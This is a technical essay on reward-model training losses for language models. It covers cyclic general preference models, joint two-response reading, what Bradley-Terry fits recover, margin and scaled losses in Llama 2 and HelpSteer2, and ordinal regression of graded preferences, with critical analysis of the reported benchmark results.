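Since σ(0.866) is about 0.70, each response has a 70% chance of beating the next one round the circle. For vectors of length 1, s is the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second. If all the vectors lie within one half of the circle, the model's preferences form an ordinary ranking. A cycle is possible only if the vectors spread over more than half the circle. The Bradley-Terry vectors all have b = 1, so they lie in the upper half and cannot form a cycle.

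The 0.70 applies to the formula as written. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided s by 0.1 before applying the sigmoid, which would make the preferences between the same three vectors near-certain. Their network also uses the prompt to compute scaling factors that can strengthen or weaken each group of entries.

They prove that long enough vectors can reproduce any table of preference probabilities in which the two orders of each pair sum to 1. This generality makes unseen comparisons harder to predict when data are scarce. In Bradley's taste test, one worth per variant was enough to predict a comparison that no judge had made. Without transitivity, knowing that people prefer A to B and B to C does not determine how A compares with C, so the prediction depends on how the network places the vectors.

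The general preference model takes little more computation than a reward model. The network processes each of 32 responses once, and simple arithmetic on the resulting vectors gives all 496 pairwise predictions. But a response no longer has a score of its own, so its value in reinforcement learning depends on what it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues use its average s against samples from the current language model. If the language model produces A, B and C equally often, each averages zero and training doesn't push the model towards any of them, just as with equal Bradley-Terry scores. If it mostly produces A, then C gets a high average because it beats A. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and treats alignment as a two-player game. In the three-way cycle, the solution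 of such a game is to produce each response a third of the time, because no alternative then wins on average.

### Cyclic data and ordinary benchmarks

To test the general preference model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of 216 to 363 examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate ratings for instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They created the cycles by changing the criterion between pairs, for example preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. The general preference model predicted every preference correctly on all four datasets. A Bradley-Terry model with the same 2-billion-parameter base scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but three of the four are close to 67%, the most a strict ranking can achieve on three-way cycles.

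The experiment confirms that the model can learn cycles when they are present. It is weak evidence about how well the model generalises, because the model was trained for 50 passes over the training pairs and tested on other pairs from the same dataset.

The comparison on RewardBench is closer to ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry and general preference models on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection. With a 2-billion-parameter base, the best general preference model scored 82.3% on average, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the averages were 91.9% and 90.6%.

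Cycles can't explain these gains directly. Each RewardBench item has one chosen and one rejected response, so a single score per response could get every item right. The improvement must come from how the vector model learns or generalises. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different vector entries capture different qualities, such as correctness and style, and that the scaling factors adjust their importance to the prompt. They also tried 16 variants for each base model, changing the vector length and whether the model used scaling factors and normalised the vectors. With the smaller base, all 16 beat Bradley-Terry by more than 5 points, including those without scaling factors. With the larger base, three of the 16 did worse than Bradley-Terry, so the advantage there is no bigger than the effect of these design choices. None of the variants tests the effect of dividing s by 0.1, which makes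 the predicted probabilities ten times as sensitive to changes in s. The Bradley-Terry loss that Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't include this division.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each kind of preference model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4-turbo. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the general preference model gave a higher win rate than Bradley-Terry in all 12 settings. It also produced longer answers, and when the benchmark corrected for length, Bradley-Terry was ahead in 10 of the 12. In the last round of one setting, the raw win rates were 48.3% for the general model and 44.2% for Bradley-Terry, but the length-controlled rates were 37.7% and 42.2%. Judges are known to rate long answers higher, which could account for much of the apparent gain.

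### How common are cycles in real preferences?

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often cycles occur in existing preference data. They use examples from UltraFeedback to argue that cycles can arise without a change of criterion. In one, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi. They reason that A beats B because A is more accurate, that some evaluators would prefer B to C because C describes a different institution, and that others would prefer C to A because C is thorough. These reasons are plausible, but no one voted on the pairs. The four ratings average 3.5 for A, 3.25 for B and 4.25 for C, which ranks C first, A second and B third, without a cycle.

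Typical preference datasets can't show whether people's preferences form cycles, because detecting a cycle requires at least three comparisons among responses to the same prompt, and most prompts have only one. Even with all three comparisons, a single vote on each would be misleading, because a quarter of such triples would form cycles if people had no preference and chose at random. An informative study would need many votes on every pair.

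The extra freedom could also be useful when preferences contain no cycles. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer A to C. Bradley-Terry requires the log-odds of preferring A to C to equal the sum of the other two log-odds, so its best fit with equal numbers of comparisons is about 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C, and 82% for A over C. The general preference model can fit all three figures exactly. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bertrand and colleagues which found that real-world games are often transitive but not additive. If language-model preferences are similar, a single score would usually give the right order but the wrong probabilities. This would have little effect on best-of-N selection but could affect reinforcement learning more, because reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

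### Reading both responses together

Another way to avoid a single score is to give a network both responses at once and train it to predict which one people prefer. The network can then compare them in detail, for instance by checking where two proofs diverge, and it can represent cyclic preferences because it makes a separate prediction for each pair.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to a reward model for robots. The "responses" are videos of attempts at a task, and the prompt is an instruction such as "fold the towel". A 4-billion-parameter vision-language model takes the instruction and two videos as input and predicts which attempt did better. It also estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame of the first video. The preference labels come mainly from how the dataset was built. For example, a successful attempt is labelled as better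 than a failed one, and a video played forwards is labelled as better than a version that partly rewinds.

In an ablation, Liang and colleagues replaced the joint prediction with a Bradley-Terry loss on separate scores for the two videos. They tested both versions on videos from three institutions that were not in the training data, and some of these videos showed robots that were not in it either. They measured reward alignment, which is the correlation between estimated progress and elapsed time in successful attempts. They also scored how well the model's ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts matched the correct ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1.

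| Preference objective | Reward alignment | Trajectory ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.862 | 0.325 |
| Joint reading | 0.945 | 0.643 |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for joint reading (0.948 and 0.655) than the table does, but the table's values match those in the paper's other tables. The difference is large with either set of figures, and it appears on unfamiliar data.

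Both measures, however, use the progress estimate for a single video, not the joint preference prediction. The network's attention mask makes this estimate depend only on the instruction and the frames seen so far. Joint reading therefore improved a single-video score through the parameters that the two tasks share. Cyclic preferences are unlikely to explain the gain, since labels that put success above failure already form a ranking. Liang and colleagues think that joint reading makes better use of the pretrained attention mechanism and depends less on keeping scores calibrated across batches. Their Bradley-Terry version may also have been poorly tuned. Adding Bradley-Terry preferences barely improved on the ranking score of 0.292 from training on progress labels without preference data, and they say they didn't search extensively over training settings.

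A model with only a joint output has no score for a single response. Picking the best of 32 responses therefore requires up to 496 comparisons, or a tournament whose winner may depend on how the responses are paired if the preferences contain cycles. Robometer avoids this problem by keeping a separate progress output.

The second property lost is consistency when the order of the responses is swapped. In most language models each token can attend only to earlier ones, so tokens in the second response can attend to the first response, but not the reverse. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order during training reduces the effect without removing it. If a model gives A an 80% chance of winning when A comes first and 60% when it comes second, averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives 71% and restores consistency, but the network has to run twice as many times.

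### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when its assumption is false

Most developers still fit a single score, so it matters what they get when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the expected loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of

average over compared pairs of KL(q ‖ p)

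Here q is the rate at which annotators prefer one response to the other, p is the model's prediction, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is zero only when p equals q. Training therefore fits the Bradley-Terry probabilities as closely as possible to the true ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

The weighting by frequency has practical consequences. In the three-way cycle with true probabilities of 0.70, the best fit depends on how often annotators compare C with A:

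| Comparisons of C and A, relative to each other pair | Predicted A over B | Predicted B over C | Predicted C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One tenth as often | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Never | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row. In the last row, the model fits its training data perfectly but predicts the wrong preference with high confidence for the pair left out of training. Validation on the same kinds of pairs as those in the training data would not reveal the error.

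Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the assumption holds exactly. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two distributions given the prompt, then the Bradley-Terry score of a response is the log of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. This condition can hold even when the score is of little use. If a developer takes all chosen responses from a strong model and all rejected ones from a weak model, the score measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to have written the response, so it also reflects any habits of phrasing unrelated to quality. If the chosen response is made by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that Bradley-Terry may not fit.

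In a synthetic test, small networks were trained on preferences that followed Bradley-Terry and on altered preferences that didn't but had the same closest Bradley-Terry fit. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed Bradley-Terry, but only to 6.6 points when they didn't.

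Even when the assumption holds, the training pairs may not determine the scores of the test responses. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. Take two candidate reward models, f and g, from the family that the network can represent. Calculate how much their reward gaps differ on the training pairs, and divide by how much f − g varies among the test responses to each prompt:

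connectivity = minimum over f and g of [ average over training pairs of (Δf − Δg)² ] / [ average variance of f − g within test prompts ]

Low connectivity means that two candidates can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test responses. In the simplest case, where each item has its own score, connectivity is zero if the items fall into two groups that no one has compared with each other, because adding 10 to every score in one group leaves the training loss unchanged. The paper's bound on the error in the learned gaps grows in proportion to 1/connectivity. Connectivity depends on the network as well as the data, because an architecture can remove ambiguity by ruling out one of two conflicting candidates.

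Pukdee and colleagues tried the measure on real data by training four linear reward models on fixed Llama embeddings. Each model used 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and all four were tested on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training data | Average learned reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
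| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave better results than the two datasets that emphasise safety, despite its smaller gaps, and its high connectivity may explain why. UltraFeedback did best with lower connectivity than SHP, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its larger gaps, though its prompts also matched the test prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, so connectivity doesn't reliably predict which dataset will give better results. The test labels contain no cycles because they came from a Skywork reward model that gives each response a single score. The differences in accuracy therefore reflect how well each dataset covers the test prompts, and don't measure what is lost by forcing real annotators' preferences into a single score.

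## Giving strong preferences more force: Llama 2's margin and HelpSteer2's scaled loss

Annotators often record how much better the chosen response was, but the Bradley-Terry loss ignores this. A pair with a correct answer and a dangerous one gets the same loss as a pair of good answers with slightly different layouts if the two reward gaps are equal. There are two simple ways to put preference strength into the loss. Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) subtracted a margin inside the sigmoid. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the whole loss by the strength.

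### A margin inside the sigmoid or a multiplier outside it

Let m be a number for preference strength, for example 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The two losses are

margin: L = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled: L = −m log σ(Δ)

and their slopes with respect to the reward gap are

margin: dL/dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ − m))

scaled: dL/dΔ = −m(1 − σ(Δ))

The margin moves the Bradley-Terry curve m points to the right. With a margin of 3, a pair with a gap of 2 gets the same gradient as a pair without a margin at a gap of −1, as if the model had ranked it wrongly. In the scaled loss, m is a pair weight that multiplies the usual error weight. The table gives the size of the slope for a pair of strength 3.

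| Reward gap | Plain Bradley-Terry | Margin of 3 | Scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 2.642 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.358 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.054 |

At a gap of 2, the model already gives the recorded preference a probability of 88%, yet the margin makes the gradient six times as large. The margin does little for a pair that the model ranks wrongly, because the gradient of the margin loss can't exceed 1. Scaling triples the gradient everywhere, which matters most where the gradient is already large. The two methods give equal gradients at a gap of about 0.85. Scaling gives the larger gradient below that gap, and the margin does above it.

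This suggests that the margin will mostly widen gaps on strong pairs that are already in the right order, which leaves ranking accuracy unchanged, while scaling will make strong pairs that are still in the wrong order count for more in training.

Wang and colleagues also worry that the margin could move the model away from predictions it already gets right, because it can give those predictions a high loss. If the model correctly ranks a "much better" pair with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.127, which is higher than the plain loss of 1.313 on a pair ranked wrongly by 1 point. The gradient from the correctly ranked pair always widens that pair's gap, so it could undo a correct prediction only through the shared parameters, by disturbing the order of another pair.

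In the scaled loss, the ratios between preference strengths matter much more than their absolute sizes. Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts its step size to the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying every pair's loss by 3 would have had almost no effect.

### What happens to a disputed pair

Suppose a share q of annotators prefers response A to response B, and all annotators give their preference the same strength rating. The scaled loss then multiplies each annotator's term by the same constant, so the reward gap that minimizes the loss stays the same, at 1.10 for q = 0.75.

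A margin moves the best gap. If training subtracts m whichever response wins, the average loss is

−q log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ − m)

Setting the slope to zero and writing x for e^Δ gives

(1 − q)x² − (2q − 1)e^m x − q = 0

With q = 0.75, a margin of 1 raises the gap from 1.10 to about 1.78, and a margin of 3 raises it to about 3.70. The model then predicts that 86% of annotators would prefer A with the smaller margin and 98% with the larger, when only 75% do. If annotators are evenly split, the gap stays at 0 at any margin.

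The exaggeration carries over into reinforcement learning. With a penalty strength of 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 3 with the plain loss, about 6 with a margin of 1, and about 40 with a margin of 3.

The two losses behave more alike when one camp's preference is stronger than the other's. Suppose annotators are evenly split, but those who favour A call it much better (3) and those who favour B call it slightly better (1). The scaled loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log 3, or about 1.10. The margin loss is lowest when the gap is half the difference between the margins, which is 1. In both losses, the designer's choice of 3, 2 and 1 determines how much the strength of a preference counts relative to the number of annotators who hold it.

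Nothing about annotators justifies that rate. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that neither loss is based on a model of how people assign grades. The margin loss also isn't the likelihood of a choice between two responses, because the probabilities of the two outcomes don't sum to 1. At equal scores and a margin of 1, σ(Δ − m) is 0.27 for each response, which gives a total of 0.54. The scaled loss can be read as counting a "much better" label as three separate records of the same preference, but one person's strong opinion isn't equivalent to agreement among three people.

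### Llama 2's margins and why Llama 3 dropped them

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, compared responses from two variants of the model, and graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better or unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Touvron and colleagues tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness model. From the strongest grade to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows ranking accuracy in per cent on Meta's helpfulness test set.

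| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The accuracy gain is largest on the clearest pairs, at 1.6 points with the large margins. Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on these pairs the most important for improving the language model. On average, however, the margins add only about half a point. Moving from small to large margins lowers accuracy on the weakest grade by 0.7 points. The margin for that grade is zero in both sets, so the change must come through the shared parameters.

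Touvron and colleagues give no error bars. They held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 batches, so the helpfulness test set has at most about 14,000 pairs, and the standard error of each average is at least 0.4 points. Comparisons between the three models are more precise because all three were tested on the same pairs, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are still weak evidence that one model is better. The test pairs also came from the same collection effort as the training data, so the ablation doesn't show how well the models handle unfamiliar prompts or responses.

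The margins had a clearer effect on the scores themselves. Touvron and colleagues plotted the scores of the test responses and found that the margin pushed them towards two extremes, with the larger margin doing so more strongly. We would expect this from the gradients, since the margin keeps widening gaps that are already large. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning methods such as proximal policy optimisation can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution. Scores bunched at two values would also give a language model little guidance on how to improve an answer already in the upper group.

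Meta removed the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures, so it is unclear how quickly the benefit shrank or whether it disappeared.

Meta still used preference strength in Llama 3. Annotators again chose among four grades, and the team trained the reward model only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better". This filter is equivalent to giving pairs a weight of 1 in the two stronger grades and 0 in the two weaker ones. It also left only two grades for a margin to distinguish, which may partly explain why the margin had become less useful.

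Most developers still discard preference strength, although Lambert notes that using it has improved some models. One obstacle is the cost of human grades, which *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) avoids by setting the margin from the reward model's confidence.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Wang and colleagues wanted to settle the broader question of whether to train reward models on comparisons or by regression on ratings of single responses. Existing datasets had either ratings or preferences, so any difference in results could have come from the data rather than the training method. Subtracting ratings to get preferences had worked poorly in their early experiments. Two responses can both get a 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable.

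They therefore released preferences for HelpSteer2, a dataset that already had ratings. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Under the guidelines, they were to choose "slightly better" only when both responses were equally correct and followed instructions equally well, and "much better" when, for instance, only one answer was correct.

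Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three judgements differed by more than two points, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators always agree, rose from 0.489 for the raw judgements to 0.878. Part of that rise is automatic because the procedure removes judgements that disagree.

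The cleaning also removes pairs whose judgements disagree about which response is better. If the kept judgements include both −1 and 1 and span no more than two points, their average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. The judgements for each remaining pair therefore all favour the same response. For such a pair taken alone, none of the three losses reaches its minimum at a finite reward gap, so preference strength affects only how strongly training widens the gap and when that effect fades.

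The ratings and preferences agreed closely but not completely. The difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference score. When both responses had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues trained all their models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested them on the first RewardBench. The regression model that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0, and the one that predicted all five attributes scored 92.4. They tried two starting points for the Bradley-Terry losses.

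| Loss | Starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Starting from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Scaled Bradley-Terry and helpfulness regression did about equally well when both started from the language model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotation, including preference strength. But how the loss uses preference strength also seems to matter, because the margin loss used the same strengths as the scaled loss and did no better than the plain loss when training started from the language model.

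The changes within categories were larger and less consistent than the changes in the overall scores. Compared with the plain loss from the same starting point, scaling raised the score on difficult chat questions from 80.3 to 83.5 and on safety from 90.5 to 93.2, but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9 to 96.0. The margin raised the safety score to 94.6 and lowered the other two scores.

These differences are too small to be conclusive. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so an accuracy of 92% would have a standard error of about 0.5 points even if every item counted equally. For each run, Wang and colleagues evaluated the last checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss, then reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. This makes the scores for every training loss somewhat optimistic and weakens RewardBench as a test on unfamiliar data.

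Data cleaning affected the score about as much as the choice of loss did. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, their model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using all the annotations on each pair, instead of the three closest to each other, reduced it further, to 92.3. They also found 42 training prompts that shared a run of seven words with a RewardBench prompt, and removing these lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3.

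Wang and colleagues also tested joint reading, in which the network sees both responses at once. A model trained to write a justification and then name the better response scored 88.1, and a version that only named the better response scored 90.0. Joint reading did worse than Bradley-Terry here, although it had a large advantage in the Robometer experiments on robot videos. They suspect that the task is harder to learn, and they caution that the dataset was small and the justifications had no fixed format.

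### The combination that reached 94.1

The best model used both kinds of label. Wang and colleagues first trained the helpfulness regression model, then continued training it on the preferences with the scaled loss, which gave a score of 93.7. They then applied ExPO, which extends the change in weights between two models further in the same direction. They searched for the best size of extension and chose 1.52 times the original change. The resulting model scored 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

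The preferences contributed information that the ratings lacked. When Wang and colleagues repeated the second stage with preferences computed from the HelpSteer2 ratings, the model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from. Reversing the stages, with regression after scaled Bradley-Terry training, gave only 92.2. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch in scale, since helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4 and Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range. The final model's scores on RewardBench responses ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scored −15 was about equally likely to be chosen or rejected. The regression model is therefore better for filtering training data with an absolute quality threshold.

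It is less clear that the scaled loss produces better language models. Wang and colleagues trained models with plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO and compared them on Arena Hard, where a GPT-4 model judges responses to 500 difficult user queries. The scores were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with 95% confidence intervals of about 3 points either way. On AlpacaEval with length control, they were 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. Wang and colleagues call the scaled version the best and take this as support for modelling preference strength, but the differences are too small relative to the uncertainty to show which version is best.

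Reinforcement learning with the reward model that scored 94.1 raised the Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0. HelpSteer2 didn't run the same training with a plain or margin reward model, so we can't tell how much of this large improvement came from the scaled loss.

### After RewardBench

A score of 94.1 on the first RewardBench no longer stands out. In May 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the same NVIDIA group, reported that top models exceeded 95% and called the benchmark no longer relevant for comparing the strongest reward models. It also described flaws in the benchmark's items. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen response puts its answer in a box and the rejected one puts it after a heading, so a model can find the right response from formatting alone. GPT-4 supplied some of the labels for difficult chat questions, which favours reward models trained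 on GPT-4's judgements.

Their new dataset has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor, and adds science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Annotators used the same three grades of strength. The best conventional reward model trained on it scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, a benchmark for models that act as judges. These scores are about 10 points higher than those of earlier reward models. Because the dataset's size, subjects and annotators also changed, we can't tell how much the strength grades contributed to the improvement.

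In the general, science and programming parts of the dataset, most preferences cluster around "better", while in the multilingual part they cluster around no preference. One company supplied the annotators for the first three parts, and another supplied the multilingual annotators. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less. The second explanation fits HelpSteer2-Preference better, because its grades also cluster near zero even though the first company supplied its annotators. To the extent that the first explanation is right, a scaled loss would give some pairs more weight because of who labelled them.

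### When a negligible difference gets the larger gradient

Human grades are coarse, but in combinatorial optimisation the difference between two options can be computed exactly. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks on problems such as orienteering, in which a traveller who can cover only a limited distance chooses which places to visit to collect the most prizes. The network builds several routes for the same map, and a program computes the total prize each route collects. Standard preference optimisation then keeps only which route collected more.

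The loss has the Bradley-Terry form, and a route's score is 0.05 times the log of the probability the network gives that route. Zhang and colleagues consider two pairs.

| | True difference in reward | Difference in log-probability | Predicted probability of the correct preference | Error weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second pair | 0.01 | −50 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

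In the first pair, one route is far better than the other, but the network scores them about equally. In the second pair, the routes are almost equally good, but the network scores the slightly worse one much higher. The error weight is nearly twice as large for the second pair, so training corrects that mistake more strongly, even though choosing the worse route would make little difference. The same can happen when a language reward model confidently misorders two almost equally good answers.

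To correct this, Zhang and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

1 + λ · (true difference) / (average difference in the batch)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. If the two pairs above formed a whole batch, λ = 0.5 would give the first pair a gradient factor of 1.00 and the second 0.93. With λ = 1 the factors would be 1.50 and 0.93. These are the two values used in the experiments, and at the lower one the correction only just reverses the order in this extreme case.

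The version they tested has a further term. It includes every pair twice, once in each direction, with a weight of 1 for the wrong direction and the weight above for the right one. The best gap in score is then finite:

Δ = log(1 + λ · (true difference) / (average difference))

With λ = 0.5, the gap settles at 0.41 for a pair with an average difference and at 0.92 for a pair with three times that difference. This uses magnitude more strongly than HelpSteer2's scaled loss does, because the true difference determines the target gap. In HelpSteer2's loss, a larger strength makes training push harder on an undisputed pair but sets no target.

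Zhang and colleagues trained networks on orienteering maps with 100 locations and tested them on larger maps without further training. The table shows how much less prize money the networks' routes collected than those found by Compass, a specialised search algorithm. A negative number means that the network's routes collected more.

| Training objective | 100 locations | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
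| Preference optimisation without weights | −0.4% | 56.0% | 64.4% | 70.6% |
| Reward-weighted preference optimisation | −0.5% | 7.7% | 13.9% | 19.3% |

The two objectives perform almost identically on maps of the training size, but their results differ greatly on larger maps. The weighted method's advantage also appeared on a public collection of irregular maps. In the largest of these, with more than 2,000 locations, the shortfall was about 36% with the weights and 76% without them. However, on a prize-collecting problem with random prizes and 500 locations, the weighted method did slightly worse, with a shortfall of 27.7% compared with 27.4%.

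The tested method adds both the weights and the term for the wrong direction, so the comparison changes two things at once. In the training curves, average route quality fluctuated widely under plain preference optimisation, less with the weights, and least with both changes, which suggests that each contributes.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to language reward models. Zhang and colleagues list their method's need for exact rewards as a limitation. For a language model, the weights would have to come from human grades like those in HelpSteer2, where annotators' raw judgements showed only moderate agreement on which response was better and by how much.

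## Modelling graded answers and ties as probabilities

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues object to soft labels, which replace each grade with a probability, for the same reason they object to the margin and scaled losses. In all three methods, a designer picks a number for each grade without modelling how people choose grades, and has to retune the numbers whenever a dataset uses different grades.

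Their alternative is ordinal regression, a long-established statistical method for ordered answers such as star ratings. It assigns a probability to each grade and fits the whole model by maximum likelihood.

### From a reward gap to a grade

HelpSteer2 has seven grades, from "the first response is much better" through "no difference" to "the second is much better". Let Δ be the first response's score minus the second's. Six thresholds divide the possible gaps into seven intervals, one for each grade. The annotator's impression of the gap is Δ plus a random error with a logistic distribution, and the annotator reports the grade whose interval contains that impression. For a grade between a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b,

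P(grade) = σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ)

Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The table gives the probability of each grade at three reward gaps.

| Grade | Interval | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First much better | above 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| First better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.135 | 0.258 | 0.318 |
| First slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.107 |
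| No difference | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.047 |
| Second slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.018 |
| Second better | −3 to −1.5 | 0.135 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Second much better | below −3 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The loss is the negative log of the probability of the recorded grade. Its slope with respect to the gap simplifies to

dL/dΔ = 1 − σ(a − Δ) − σ(b − Δ)

which is zero when Δ lies midway between the two thresholds. A "slightly better" label therefore pulls the gap towards 1, from above as well as from below. At a gap of 3 the slope is 0.742, so training narrows the gap. The plain, margin and scaled losses would all keep widening it.

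The top grade has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(Δ − 3). This is Llama 2's margin loss with a margin of 3, except that the threshold is learned along with the reward model.

When the thresholds are learned, the scores and thresholds can grow without limit, because once every training pair lies in the right interval, multiplying both by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, which also keeps the scores in a stable range. They chose λ between 0.1 and 5 depending on the model and dataset, so the method still has one number to set by hand.

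The designer also decides whether to make the thresholds symmetric around zero, as they are in the example. With symmetric thresholds, swapping the two responses mirrors the probabilities. Asymmetric thresholds can represent an annotator who favours whichever response comes first, which the Bradley-Terry model can't do, but they double the number of thresholds to learn.

### Results against the hand-set losses

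Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and compared three hand-set losses with three ordinal ones. One of the ordinal losses, all-threshold, adds a penalty for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. It doesn't assign probabilities to grades. The table shows accuracies in per cent, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset.

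| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8 | 75.4 |
| Scaled | 62.0 | 76.8 |
| Soft label | 59.9 | 73.8 |
| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 63.8 | 78.5 |
| Ordinal likelihood, asymmetric thresholds | 60.1 | 75.1 |
| All-threshold | 60.7 | 75.3 |

The symmetric version did best on average, but it came first in only four of the six combinations on RM-Bench and three on RewardBench. The other two ordinal losses did slightly worse than the margin loss, so modelling grades as probabilities doesn't guarantee better generalisation. Restricting the thresholds to be symmetric also seems to matter.

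Each result comes from a single training run, and a test with corrupted grades suggests that runs vary by several points. Afsharrad and colleagues moved some of the training grades one level up or down at random. The RewardBench score was 84.3 with the original grades, 80.8 when they moved three quarters of them, and 84.6 when they moved all of them. The extra corruption is unlikely to have helped, so much of this variation is probably chance, and it is larger than the symmetric loss's average advantage. The test also suggests that the method tolerates imprecise grades, although a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into "no difference" but never reverses a preference. Replacing half the grades with random ones lowered the score to 75.7.

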